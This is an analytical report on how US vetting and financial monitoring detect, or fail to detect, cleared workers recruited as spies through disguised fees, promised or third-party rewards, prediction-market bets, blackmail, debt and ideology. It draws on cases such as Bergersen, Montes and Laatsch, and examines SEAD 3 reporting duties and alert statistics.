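### Borrowing the signs of a sham consultant

Companies that bribe foreign officials often pay through consultants, so auditors have long experience of disguised fees. Sokenu (2010) describes a complaint involving the drilling company Pride International. The complaint alleged that a manager in Venezuela had authorised about $384,000 in payments to outside companies, on the understanding that they would forward the money to an official of a state-owned company. The charges in the case included bribery, false statements to accountants and breaches of bookkeeping rules.

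Auditors commonly look for vague contracts, fees out of proportion to the work, and consultants in an unrelated line of business. They also question payments in cash or to third parties. In the Pride case, the outside companies were intermediaries between the payer and the official. Fondren was both the official and the consultant, so the client needed investigating. The table adapts these warning signs to his case.

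| Warning sign | Was it present in Fondren's case? | What an official would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague description of the work | No, the papers had set topics | Contract or invoices |
| Fee too high for the work | Not obviously | A sample of the work and the price |
| Consultant has only one client | Yes | A list of clients |
| Client's business has little use for the work | Yes, in part | The client's name and a public search |
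| The real client is someone else | Yes | A truthful answer from the worker, or private messages |
| Payment in cash | Yes, after he joined the Pentagon | The worker's account of how the client pays, or evidence from the client |
| Requests follow the worker's access | Yes, by 2007 | The papers and the agency's computer records |

The fourth sign would have been the easiest to check. Kuo advised companies doing business in China, so he could claim some interest in US policy there, but it is much harder to see why a restaurant owner would pay for the agenda of a military meeting.

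A company's auditor can demand contracts, invoices and payment records, but a vetting official depends largely on what the worker hands over, apart from the agency's computer records. If the worker declares a consultancy, the official can ask for the client's name, a contract and a few recent papers. Most honest consultants could provide these in an afternoon, although some would have to protect a client's confidential information. If the worker never mentions the consultancy, the official may have no reason to ask.

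A worker can also lie, but investigators can disprove a specific lie more easily than they can resolve a vague suspicion about money. Fondren told the FBI that his papers drew only on press reports and his own experience. Agents could compare that answer with the papers, and it led to one of his three convictions.

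## What if the reward comes later, or goes to someone else?

A recruiter can offer a cleared worker a job after retirement, money held abroad or school fees for a child. Continuous vetting would rarely detect such a reward, because the automated checks search for the worker's own records and stop when the worker leaves government. The recruiter, however, has to convince the worker that the reward will come. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, trusted a friend who offered him a future in business, but the friend still gave him cash in the meantime.

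### What would exist on record

These rewards take three forms. A promise is an offer of a future benefit, such as a job, a partnership or a safe home in another country. A deferred payment is money that the recruiter holds until the worker has left the post. A third-party benefit goes to a relative, a friend or a cause the worker supports.

| Reward | Record that may exist while the worker has access | Why the automated checks may miss it |
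|---|---|---|
| Promise | Messages, shared trips, a disclosure form | No money has moved |
| Deferred payment | The recruiter's accounts, or a report of a foreign account in the worker's name | The recruiter may hold the money, and the checks end when the worker leaves |
| Third-party benefit | Bank records and suspicious activity reports in the recipient's name | The system searches by the worker's details |

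Financial disclosure forms can reveal an honest job offer, because many federal officials must list agreements about future employment. A conflict-of-interest law also bars officials from handling matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. But a worker who has promised secrets in return for a job is unlikely to disclose it. The forms can also miss rewards that go to relatives, because even those that cover a spouse and dependent children leave out a grown son or an elderly parent.

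### Gregg Bergersen's retirement plan

Bergersen had a top secret clearance and worked at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages US arms sales to other countries. He was 51, with a wife and child to support, and he worried about his income after government and hoped for a well-paid job with a defence company, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Tai Shen Kuo, the businessman who also paid James Fondren, led Bergersen to believe that once he retired he would become an employee or part owner of a company selling US defence technology to Taiwan, the Department of Justice said.

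From March 2007 to February 2008, Bergersen gave Kuo information classified as secret, much of it about arms sales to Taiwan. Bergersen did not know that Kuo was passing it to China. Kuo treated him as a friend and gave him dinners, presents and trips to Las Vegas. On one trip, in April 2007, Kuo handed him $3,000 in cash to play poker, according to Fox News' *Defense Department Analyst Pleads Guilty to Passing on Data*. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the gambling money totalled several thousand dollars and that Kuo received $50,000 from the Chinese government.

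Today's automated checks would have found very little. The job had only been discussed. The known cash payment was well below the threshold for a currency report, and Bergersen could gamble it away without depositing it. The Las Vegas trips were domestic, so they would not have appeared in foreign travel records. Kuo was an American citizen, so the duty to report close contacts with foreigners might not have covered him.

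The FBI found Bergersen by watching Kuo, and filmed Kuo tucking cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket in a car. Bergersen pleaded guilty in March 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison. According to UPI's *Ex-Pentagon employee sentenced for spying* (2008), the prosecutor told reporters that Bergersen had predicted he would go to jail if anyone found out. He took that risk for a little cash and the hope of a second career.

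### Money in Moscow and tuition in China

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. According to the FBI's affidavit, his handlers gave him more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds and told him they were holding about $800,000 more in a Moscow bank. The Soviets made Aldrich Ames a similar promise of $2 million. No American bank could have reported either of these promised sums. Ames's colleague noticed him spending the money he had already received, so a spy who agreed to wait for all of his money would have been much harder to catch.

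Some of the reward went to a close relative in the case of Candace Claiborne, a State Department office manager with a top secret clearance. When she pleaded guilty in 2019, the Justice Department said two Chinese agents had given her and her family gifts and benefits worth tens of thousands of dollars over five years. These included tuition at a Chinese fashion school, a furnished apartment and a monthly stipend. Schools and landlords in China do not report to the US Treasury, but the agents also wired money to Claiborne's own American bank account, which left a record that investigators could obtain.

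Claiborne admitted conspiring to defraud the United States by hiding her contacts with the agents and lying about them to investigators. She received 40 months in prison. Because the rules required her to report those contacts, prosecutors could charge her without having to trace each gift.

A gift to a cause the worker supports would be even harder to connect to them. The charity's records would name the donor rather than the worker, and thousands of other people might support the same cause.

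### Does the prospect of a job change what officials do?

Bergersen's case doesn't show how common his response was, but research on officials who later join firms they once dealt with provides some evidence. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Examiners could therefore have been responding to the hope of a job that nobody had promised them.

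The prospect of a job can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US financial markets regulator. They found more support for the idea that lawyers who hope to move to private practice enforce the law harder to show their skill.

The results probably differ because the future employers value different things. A law firm wants a formidable litigator, whereas a firm seeking patents benefits from a generous examiner. The patent study is the closer comparison, since a recruiter who wants secrets rewards only disloyalty. It is still a distant comparison, because a worker who copies a classified file knows that it is a crime, while an examiner who gives a borderline application the benefit of the doubt breaks no law and may not even notice the bias.

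### Proving the bargain

Federal bribery law covers an official who agrees to receive anything of value, for themselves or anyone else, in return for being influenced in their duties. A promised job or payment of a relative's school fees can therefore count as a bribe. It is hard to show that the official acted in return for it, because people also change jobs and help their children for ordinary reasons.

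Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a job with Boeing in 2002 while she was still handling its contracts. Boeing had already hired her daughter and her daughter's future husband at her request. Investigators had emails in which the daughter discussed Druyun's plans with a Boeing executive. Druyun at first denied favouring the company, but admitted it after failing a polygraph. In 2004 a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison. The jobs were not secret, so the emails and her confession were the important evidence.

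Spy cases can be simpler to prosecute. Bergersen pleaded guilty to conspiring to give national defence information to someone not entitled to it, which was a crime whatever Kuo had offered. Vetting officials need even less proof, since they must resolve doubts in favour of national security. They could suspend a worker's access over a hidden relationship with a foreign agent without proving what the worker hoped to gain. But they have to discover the relationship first, and if the reward has only been promised, there is no payment to lead them to it.

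### Why should the worker believe the promise?

A worker who passes on a secret today for money next year cannot sue if the money never comes. The recruiter already has the secret and may also have proof of the worker's crime. Hanssen recognised this problem in 2000, when he wrote to his handlers that both sides knew the money in his Moscow account was not really put away for him, except in a vague accounting sense. By then he had received a large amount of cash and diamonds, so he did not depend on that account.

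If a recruiter promises $100,000 on retirement and the worker thinks there is a 10% chance of getting it, the promise is worth at most $10,000 to the worker, and less after allowing for the wait and the risk of prison. To match $20,000 in cash, the recruiter would have to promise at least $200,000. But a liar can promise $200,000 as easily as $100,000, so the larger promise may only make the worker more suspicious.

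Kuo won Bergersen's trust through friendship. Bergersen knew him, travelled with him and could see that he was a real businessman with money to spend. The small gifts probably helped, because each one was evidence that Kuo kept his word. An anonymous contact online has none of these advantages. Herbig found that 60% of the Americans who began spying after 1990 had volunteered. Of those who were recruited, foreign intelligence services recruited 60%, and family or friends recruited 40%. The data don't cover most of the recent recruitment through messaging apps, but they suggest that spies have usually dealt with a person or a state they had some reason to trust.

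Volunteers also look for proof. Jonathan Toebbe, the naval engineer who sold submarine secrets to an undercover FBI agent, wanted confirmation that he was dealing with the foreign government he had written to. The FBI arranged a signal at a site in Washington linked to that country and sent him $10,000 in cryptocurrency as a sign of good faith before he delivered his first package. A real recruiter who had to do the same would lose much of the secrecy of a deferred reward, because a bank, a colleague or a surveillance team might notice early payments, gifts and meetings.

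An independent party could hold the money in escrow until the worker had done what was asked. This would make the promise of payment more believable, but the worker would have to trust that party instead of the recruiter, and the party would need some way to judge whether the worker had delivered. The party would also be another witness to the deal, and could steal the money or turn out to be an informant. Dutch police secretly ran Hansa Market, an illegal online marketplace that held buyers' money in escrow, for several weeks in 2017 and collected information on its users.

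A recruiter who expects to need other workers has a reason to pay the first one, since a reputation for paying helps to recruit the rest. States benefit most from this, because some are known to have sheltered their spies or traded prisoners to get them back. A new or anonymous recruiter has no such record. Even when a recruiter claims one, a worker cannot easily check it, partly because spies who were rewarded rarely say so.

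### Betting on a secret

Prediction markets pay people who bet correctly on events such as elections and wars. A cleared worker who knows when a military operation will begin can profit by betting on it, without being bribed or having to trust a recruiter.

Prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces master sergeant, used classified information to profit from bets on a mission he worked on. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he helped plan and carry out the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. He allegedly opened an account on the prediction market Polymarket on December 26, 2025, and bet about $33,034 on outcomes that included US forces entering Venezuela and Maduro losing power. He allegedly made a $409,881 profit, more than 12 times his stake.

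Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on December 7. His lawyer argues that prosecutors cannot show that the alleged crimes are linked to New York, where they brought the case, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). Fisher (2026) reported in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that the judge has also had to consider whether the bets were insider trading. Van Dyke is charged with fraud, commodities offences and an unlawful monetary transaction, but not bribery.

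Van Dyke left one record before the raid when he moved $35,000 out of his own bank account in late December, according to ClearanceJobs' *Cleared Service Member Accused of Betting on Classified Maduro Operation* (2026). But banks have 30 days to report suspicious activity, and the raid came eight days after he allegedly opened the betting account. The winnings would have been easier to notice. Prosecutors say most of them ended up in a new brokerage account, and brokers must also report suspicious activity. The SEAD 3 duty to report unusual gains also fits a large win better than a monthly bribe. Press and social media reports of odd trading in the Maduro markets appeared soon after the raid, because outsiders could see the bets, though not who had placed them.

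NEWSru.co.il (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in August that US authorities were preparing charges against a service member thought to have made more than $1 million on Polymarket. In Israel, prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian in February, and an air force officer in May. The officer said in his defence that the whole air force gambled. Police arrested an air force major in August over bets on attacks in Iran and Yemen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*.

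The February case is closer to ordinary bribery because the reservist had a partner outside the military. The Jerusalem Post reported that prosecutors planned to bring charges of bribery and serious security offences, but CTech reported that the indictment contained no national security charges.

An analytics firm identified suspected insider accounts that won $2.4 million on bets about the Iran war, with a 98% success rate, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets*. The success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because winning improbable bets is part of what makes an account suspicious. It also doesn't show how many account holders had clearances.

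The bets can do damage even if no enemy has recruited the bettor. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned in October that hostile intelligence services could track service members' bets to anticipate American movements, targets and timing (Stassis, 2026, *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information*). A foreign service could learn from a sudden rise in the odds without paying the insider. But insiders can profit this way only from knowledge of events that other people want to bet on. A recruiter who needs a particular file copied or a particular network disabled will usually still have to find someone with access and give them a reason to do it.

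## What does financial monitoring miss when the lever is blackmail or belief?

Financial monitoring can entirely miss workers who spy because of blackmail or belief. A blackmailer does not need to offer money, and someone who spies out of conviction may refuse it. Debt is a partial exception, because a credit report can show that a worker is in financial trouble before a lender exploits it. Money was not the main motive for most of the Americans known to have begun spying since 1990.

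### Motives in Herbig's data

Herbig found that money was the sole or main motive for 37% of the 67 people who began espionage or related offences from 1990 to 2015. For 35%, it was divided loyalties, meaning they put another country or cause before the United States. The table gives the number of people with each main motive.

| Sole or main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
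|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Researchers coded these motives from published sources, without interviewing the offenders. When a person had several motives, as 45 of the 67 most recent offenders did, the researchers ranked them, and the table counts only the first. Herbig calls this ranking subjective. For some people, the only evidence of motive was what they said after they were caught. In the latest group, money and divided loyalties differ by one person, so ranking one offender's motives differently could reverse their order.

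Coercion was the main motive for 7% of those who began spying before 1980 and for nobody afterwards, though it was a lesser motive for two people in each later group. Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. Communist governments lost their power over the relatives of people in the West when the Iron Curtain fell, and threatening to expose someone as gay became much less effective as Americans became more accepting. The timing fits only loosely, because coercion was already nobody's main motive among those who began in the 1980s, before the Berlin Wall came down. Chance could also explain part of the drop, since there were only five cases before 1980.

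The figures may also undercount coercion. A worker who gives in to a blackmailer has both the original secret and a crime to hide, and may keep quiet about the blackmail even after an arrest. Someone forced into a single act, such as disabling a system, gives investigators fewer chances to notice than a spy who meets a handler for years. But defendants have a good reason to claim coercion, because it may reduce their sentence. The low count is therefore fair evidence that coercion was rare among the spies who were caught, but we can infer little from it about those who were not.

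### Ana Montes

Montes spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where she became a leading analyst of the Cuban military. She began spying out of anger at US policy in Central America, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). In 1984 she was working at the Justice Department and studying at Johns Hopkins University, where she criticised US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A fellow student who was helping Cuban intelligence asked whether she would translate news articles about Nicaragua for some friends. Over dinner in New York that December, she agreed to work with a Cuban intelligence officer. She joined DIA the following year.

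Montes later said she would have turned down any offer of pay. The only money Cuba is known to have given her went to paying off her graduate school debt and buying a laptop and radio equipment. She lived alone in a modest flat. Today's financial checks would have shown a civil servant who earned a steady salary and spent little.

A 1991 reinvestigation came closer to catching her. It found that she had left out information, but reviewers decided that the interviews about it should have taught her how serious the omission was, and they renewed her access. She also passed a polygraph. She used the Privacy Act to request her own security file, which she photographed for the Cubans.

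In April 1996 a coworker reported Montes on suspicion of helping Havana influence American opinion about Cuba's shooting down of two civilian planes flown by an exile group that February. She had arranged a meeting between US officials and members of a think tank the day before the attack, and one of the think tank's representatives then told the press that Washington shared the blame. CNN (2016) reported that she had also left the Pentagon during the crisis without waiting for permission. Scott Carmichael, a DIA counterintelligence officer, interviewed her and felt she was hiding something, but other witnesses confirmed her account of the meeting. A routine reinvestigation already under way ended in March 1997 and found no concerns.

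Four years after the interview, Carmichael heard that the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent who had visited the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay at a particular time. Montes fitted that clue. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and a judge later sentenced her to 25 years in prison. A defence counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

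### Nathan Laatsch

Laatsch was an IT specialist with a top secret clearance in DIA's Insider Threat Division, which looks for disloyal staff. His spying began in March 2025, when he emailed a foreign government to say that he did not share the Trump administration's values and was willing to pass on classified information, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. The country was Germany, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by ClearanceJobs.

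Laatsch attached photographs of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but investigators identified him from other details on one card. The FBI had begun its operation after a tip, according to *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia. An undercover agent then posed as a representative of the foreign government. On May 1, Laatsch left a thumb drive for the agent in a park. It held nine documents with information marked up to top secret.

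Laatsch told the FBI he was interested in citizenship of the other country, though he was not opposed to being paid. If he had been granted citizenship, it would not have appeared in any bank record. He was arrested on May 29, 2025, pleaded guilty in August 2026, and is due to be sentenced on January 27, 2027.

Both cases began with political anger, but Cuba sought Montes out, while Laatsch volunteered. Like the naval engineer Jonathan Toebbe, he made his offer in writing, which left evidence for the authorities to find.

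### Threats to relatives and digital blackmail

A government can threaten a cleared worker through relatives who live under its control. At least 31 of the 67 recent offenders in Herbig's data had foreign relatives, but coercion of any kind played a part in only two cases. Clearance applicants must list their close relatives abroad, so vetting officials know which workers might face this pressure. Officials are much less likely to learn of an actual threat, which may come in a phone call from a parent. The vetting files whose theft was discovered in 2015 contained the same lists of relatives, so a hostile government could have used them to choose whom to threaten.

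Sexual blackmail can now be carried out remotely. In 2018 US military investigators announced that prisoners in South Carolina had extorted more than $560,000 from 442 service members. The prisoners used smuggled phones to pose as young women on dating sites, exchanged nude pictures with their targets and then claimed the woman was underage.

Those blackmailers wanted money, about $1,270 per victim on average, so their victims' accounts would show the payments. Some victims may have gone into debt to pay, which a credit check could find. A blackmailer who wanted a password or a classified file instead would leave no financial trace.

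### Taiwanese soldiers recruited through loans

Recent cases in Taiwan show how a recruiter can use debt. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taiwan prosecuted 15 Chinese espionage cases in 2024, up from three in 2021, and that the number of people indicted rose from 16 to 64. The Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan Exposes More PRC Military Infiltration Cases* reports that two-thirds of the 2024 defendants were serving or former military personnel, and lists underground banks among the recruiters' channels. These totals do not show how many cases involved loans, and some of the increase may reflect greater effort by investigators.

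In one case, prosecutors said two brothers surnamed Hsu had set up front companies in Macau and mainland China. According to the Taipei Times, the brothers advertised loans to military personnel and worked with pawnshops to find those who needed money. They offered soldiers up to a month's pay for photographs of their military identity cards and for secrets smuggled out of bases.

A lender can also reward a soldier without paying anything. A retired officer told FTV News that lenders might ask borrowers who fell behind for a harmless-looking manual in return for a period without interest. Waiving the interest on a $5,000 loan at 5% a month would save a soldier $250 a month, but no deposit would appear in any account. The lender can then ask for something more sensitive and threaten to reveal the first favour if the soldier refuses.

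Other soldiers took ordinary bribes and blamed debts or other money trouble. TVBS News reported that Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the sentences of one group whose members cited financial difficulties and had received between about $8,300 and $21,100 each. Explanations offered after an arrest are weak evidence of motive. Recruiters can also make contact without a loan. In April, the Ciaotou District Prosecutors Office (2026) announced a case in which hostile forces overseas had allegedly bribed military personnel they reached online.

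A US credit check would probably not show a debt to an underground lender or a pawnshop, because such lenders rarely report to credit bureaus. It could still show the missed payments and maxed-out credit cards that drive people to those lenders, perhaps early enough for the agency to help before the worker needs a loan from a recruiter.

### How fear of losing a clearance helps a blackmailer

Suppose a blackmailer has compromising pictures of a married technician. Exposure would damage the marriage, and if the technician also expects to lose their clearance and career, the blackmailer can demand more. Strict vetting rules, or rumours about them, can therefore strengthen the threat. The problem gets worse once the technician hands over a document, because asking for help then means confessing to a crime.

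For decades, US policy gave blackmailers leverage over gay workers. Officials denied them clearances partly because a blackmailer might threaten to expose them, but the policy meant that exposure could cost them their jobs. President Clinton's 1995 order on classified information barred agencies from drawing any conclusion about eligibility from sexual orientation alone, so being gay was no longer an official ground for losing a clearance.

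The current adjudicative guidelines give people credit for making themselves less vulnerable to exploitation. An agency can't promise that everyone who comes forward will keep their clearance, because some secrets, such as a serious crime, are good reasons to revoke it. But it could publish how often workers who report blackmail early keep theirs. If most do, publishing that figure would weaken the blackmailer's threat.

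### What other checks can find

**Travel records** helped to identify Montes, and foreign travel is now part of the automated checks. These records are most useful when investigators already know which journey to look for. Even then, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that investigators had difficulty searching for the Guantanamo visitor because the military routinely destroyed some flight records after six months. Records can also mislead. Montes made her first secret trip to Cuba through Madrid and Prague, and a flight to Spain would have looked like a holiday.

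**Interviews** can reveal beliefs, fears and family pressures that databases don't record. They produced warnings about both Ames and Montes, but reviewers didn't pursue them. Now that periodic reinvestigation has ended, interviews usually take place after an alert, and someone who lived as quietly as Montes might never trigger one.

**Polygraphs** let examiners ask directly about foreign contacts and blackmail, and some people confess when they face the test. But they have a poor record of identifying spies, since both Ames and Montes passed. In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated that, in a group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies, a polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. HSToday reported that the FBI took an average of 357 days to investigate and decide cases in which an employee's test suggested deception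 or an attempt to beat it.

**Computer monitoring** looks for the theft itself, so it can work whatever the motive. Records from a work computer helped convict James Fondren, the Pentagon official who sold papers to a friend. Such records have become more relevant, because electronic files made up 28% of the forms in which Herbig's recent offenders passed information. Another 14% came from memory, which leaves nothing to detect except that the person read a document. Laatsch copied information by hand onto a notepad and hid the pages in his socks, according to court records described by ALXnow. A log might show which documents he opened, but opening classified documents is a normal part of many jobs.

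**Colleagues' reports** can reveal an approach before any secrets are lost. In January, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024) said servicemen's reports had helped uncover a suspected recruiter who worked through an underground loan house. In October, the ministry (2024) credited military personnel with reporting a woman who used loans to recruit serving and former soldiers.

Colleagues find it harder to judge a belief than a suspicious loan. Many of Montes's colleagues knew her views on Cuba and Nicaragua, but apparently none thought them extreme enough to worry about. Many loyal officials disagree with their government, so treating dissent as a warning sign would flag far more loyal officials than spies. The coworker who reported Montes in 1996 was right, but could offer only a series of coincidences, and Montes had an answer for each.

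## Do cleared workers report suspicious approaches?

Some cleared workers report suspicious approaches, but the vetting statistics can't show what share do, because unreported approaches usually leave no record. The closest figures concern arrests and debts, where officials already knew about roughly half of the problems that automated checks found in fiscal 2021. The main reporting rule, SEAD 3, covers attempts by anyone to obtain secrets from a worker. Its coverage is weaker when the recruiter wants sabotage, or seems to be American and has not yet asked for anything improper.

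### What workers must report

ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) sets minimum reporting duties for everyone who has access to classified information or holds a sensitive post, and agencies may add to them. Workers must report an activity the directive covers before it begins or, failing that, as soon as possible after it starts.

At every clearance level, workers must submit an itinerary for personal trips abroad and must normally get approval. They must report unofficial contact with any known or suspected "foreign intelligence entity", a term that includes terrorists and other non-state groups. They must also report continuing relationships with known foreign nationals that involve affection, intimacy or personal obligation, and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. These contact rules apply whether the people met in person or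 online, but workers need not report casual public contact.

Other duties depend on the level of access, as the table shows. SEAD 3 groups less critical sensitive posts with secret clearances and more critical ones with top secret clearances.

| What the worker must report | Secret or confidential | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign travel, foreign intelligence contacts, close ties with foreigners | Yes | Yes |
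| Attempts to obtain protected information by elicitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement | Yes | Yes |
| Arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue | Yes | Yes |
| Unusual gains of $10,000 or more | No | Yes |
| Foreign bank accounts, property and business interests | No | Yes |
| Marriage, live-in partners, foreign roommates | No | Yes |

Workers must also report worrying behaviour by cleared colleagues, including criminal conduct, alcohol abuse, misuse of government computers, and "unexplained affluence or excessive indebtedness". Oddly, SEAD 3 does not require a worker with a secret clearance to report suddenly receiving $50,000, but it does require a colleague who notices the unexplained wealth to report it.

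The Pentagon appears to have closed this gap for its own staff. The Department of Defense memo *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020) requires military and civilian personnel to report everything on SEAD 3's lists, regardless of clearance level. On that reading, a soldier like Jian Zhao, who was cleared only to secret, would have had to report a large, unusual financial gain. The memo generally excludes contractors, and DCSA's *SEAD 3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* lists financial anomalies as reportable only at the top secret level.

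### Who receives the reports, and what silence can cost

Government workers report suspicious approaches to the agency that sponsors their clearance, usually through a security officer. Contractor staff tell their company's security officer. The federal contractor rule, eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, requires the company to report damaging information and suspicious contacts to the government agency that oversees its security, which is DCSA for most defence contractors. The company must also report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI.

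An agency can revoke the clearance of a worker who fails to report. Under the Pentagon memo, someone who kept quiet about a coworker can also lose their clearance, if the department proves it. Penalties may differ between agencies, because ODNI's *Frequently Asked Questions for Departments and Agencies* leaves each agency to set its own thresholds for reporting and discipline. Failing to report can also contribute to a criminal case, as it did for Candace Claiborne, who hid her contacts with Chinese agents.

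### What the alert figures show

Because reviewers record whether anyone had already reported a problem, the alerts give a rough measure of compliance.

ClearanceJobs Blog reported that 8,000 of the 19,000 alerts on contractor staff in part of fiscal 2021 concerned issues that had not been reported beforehand, and described this as 48% of cleared contractors. That percentage is wrong, as 8,000 is 42% of the 19,000 alerts. If each of the 8,000 concerned a different person, they would involve 57% of the 14,000 people with alerts, but less than 1% of the roughly one million contractor staff with clearances. The 48% probably comes from Marianna Martineau, a DCSA official who, according to ClearanceJobs, told an advisory committee that 48% of alerts concerned issues not previously known.

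A later DCSA slide (2021) is closer to the recalculated figure. It shows 44,000 valid alerts, of which 19,000 (43%) were not previously known. This 19,000 is a different count from the blog's and may include military and civilian staff. On these figures, somebody had already reported between 52% and 58% of the problems.

That range does not show how often workers obey the rules:

- It counts reports from supervisors, police and other third parties as well as the worker's own, so the share of workers who reported themselves must be lower.
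- Some workers with unreported alerts had broken no rule. Lenders can report a missed payment after 30 days, but SEAD 3 requires the worker to report a debt only after 120. An alert about an arrest may arrive before the worker has had a chance to report it, and a victim of identity theft may not know about the debt at all.
- Most of the data predate the SEAD 3 duty for contractors. They had until August 24, 2021, to comply, and DCSA did not begin checking their compliance until March 2022.

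More recent figures are less useful. The Performance Accountability Council's quarterly alert chart shows no numbers and combines workers' own reports with those of third parties. ClearanceJobs' *How Security Clearance Reform Makes All of Government More Efficient* (2024) listed 54,000 unreported alerts so far that year among 4.4 million people enrolled, or about one for every 80. It did not give the number of reported alerts, so the share reported is unknown.

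How often workers report arrests and debts is also a poor guide to how often they report approaches from recruiters. Someone who has been arrested has little to gain from hiding it, knowing that the checks will probably find the record. A private message from a recruiter creates no such record. But reporting an arrest is embarrassing, whereas a worker who turns a recruiter down has done nothing wrong. The reporting rate for approaches could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for arrests.

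### Reports of recruitment attempts

Contractors' reports of suspicious contacts go to DCSA separately from the vetting alerts. According to *Suspicious Contacts*, a guide from the industry security group FISWG, the government uses these reports to learn how foreign services operate and to warn companies which technologies are targets.

Even a complete count of these reports would not give a reporting rate, because it would leave out the approaches that workers ignored or accepted. An agency could estimate the rate better by sending its staff harmless test approaches and counting how many they reported, as companies do with fake phishing emails.

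A single report can be very valuable. In 2018 Ron Rockwell Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, tried to get secrets for China from a serving officer at his old agency. According to the Justice Department, the officer reported him and then worked with the FBI as a confidential source. Agents arrested Hansen that June on his way to Seattle's airport to board a flight to China. He had received at least $800,000 from China, and a judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

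The FBI had already been investigating Hansen since 2014, but the report gave it a witness to an attempt to obtain secrets and a way to observe the next meeting. Hansen was an American and a former member of the same agency, so a worker who watched only for foreigners might not have suspected him.

### Why people stay silent

ClearanceJobs' *Self Reporting Potential Security Clearance Issues* (2011) said that many clearance holders did not know what they had to report, or thought that bad news could wait until their next reinvestigation. It estimated about 8,000 cases a year among a million contractor staff and inferred that most incidents went unreported. In fiscal 2021, DCSA handled 14,400 incidents for a contractor workforce of about the same size. Reporting may have increased, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case.

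ODNI official Valerie Kerben gave a more charitable explanation, that people "forgot to report" arrests, foreign travel and financial matters, according to Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting*. Forgetting to report an arrest is less plausible than forgetting to report a trip to Canada.

Colleagues have different reasons for not reporting. ODNI's training briefing *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* notes that after several espionage cases, coworkers said they had noticed unusual behaviour but did not know how or to whom to report it. In a 2003 study for the Defense Department, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and coworkers were willing to report conduct clearly linked to security, but reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or money trouble. They often could not see what such common problems had to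 do with espionage.

That reluctance is partly reasonable, because a report may damage an innocent colleague's career. The Pentagon memo and the contractor rule both exclude reports based only on rumour, which protects the innocent but may leave a coworker unsure whether a suspicion is strong enough to report. A bribe is especially likely to go unreported if colleagues see the spending but not its source.

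Even an obvious approach may go unreported. Jinchao Wei confided in a Navy friend, who suggested only that he delete the contact, which would have left the handler free to try another sailor. If the friend held a clearance, Wei's decision to carry on would also have been a reason to report him, although the friend may not have known that he did.

Workers may also expect a report to harm them, but ClearanceJobs' *Trusted Workforce Enters Phase 3 with Emphasis on Implementation* (2024) describes prompt self-reporting as one of the steps needed to offset damaging information, and hiding a problem can become a separate reason to revoke a clearance. For a worker who has already broken the law, reporting would mean confessing, so the best time to get a report is before the recruiter asks for anything illegal, although the worker also has the least reason to be suspicious then.

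Reporting may soon get easier, because the Performance Accountability Council planned to offer self-reporting through a new online platform by September 2026. Its progress report for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 gives no evidence on whether the platform increases reporting. The government could test this by giving some agencies access before others and comparing the share of alerts that workers had already reported. The platform would help workers who find the process confusing, but probably not those who fear the consequences.

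### When the recruiter seems to be American

Several of SEAD 3's reporting duties depend on what the worker knows. Workers must report contact with a foreign intelligence service only if they know or suspect that it is one, and the rule on close relationships covers only people they know to be foreign nationals. Neither rule requires them to report a recruiter who convincingly poses as an American.

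The duty to report attempts at elicitation, blackmail or enticement has no such limit. It applies "regardless of means" and does not mention nationality, but it covers only attempts to obtain classified information or other information that the law specifically protects. The next table shows how the text applies to some possible approaches.

| Approach | Does SEAD 3 require a report? |
|---|---|
| An apparent American offers money for a classified file | Yes |
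| An anonymous blackmailer demands a classified file | Yes |
| An apparent American offers paid work using public information | No, unless the worker suspects a foreign service or an attempt to get at secrets |
| An apparent American offers money to disable a network | Not clearly, because the offer is not for information |

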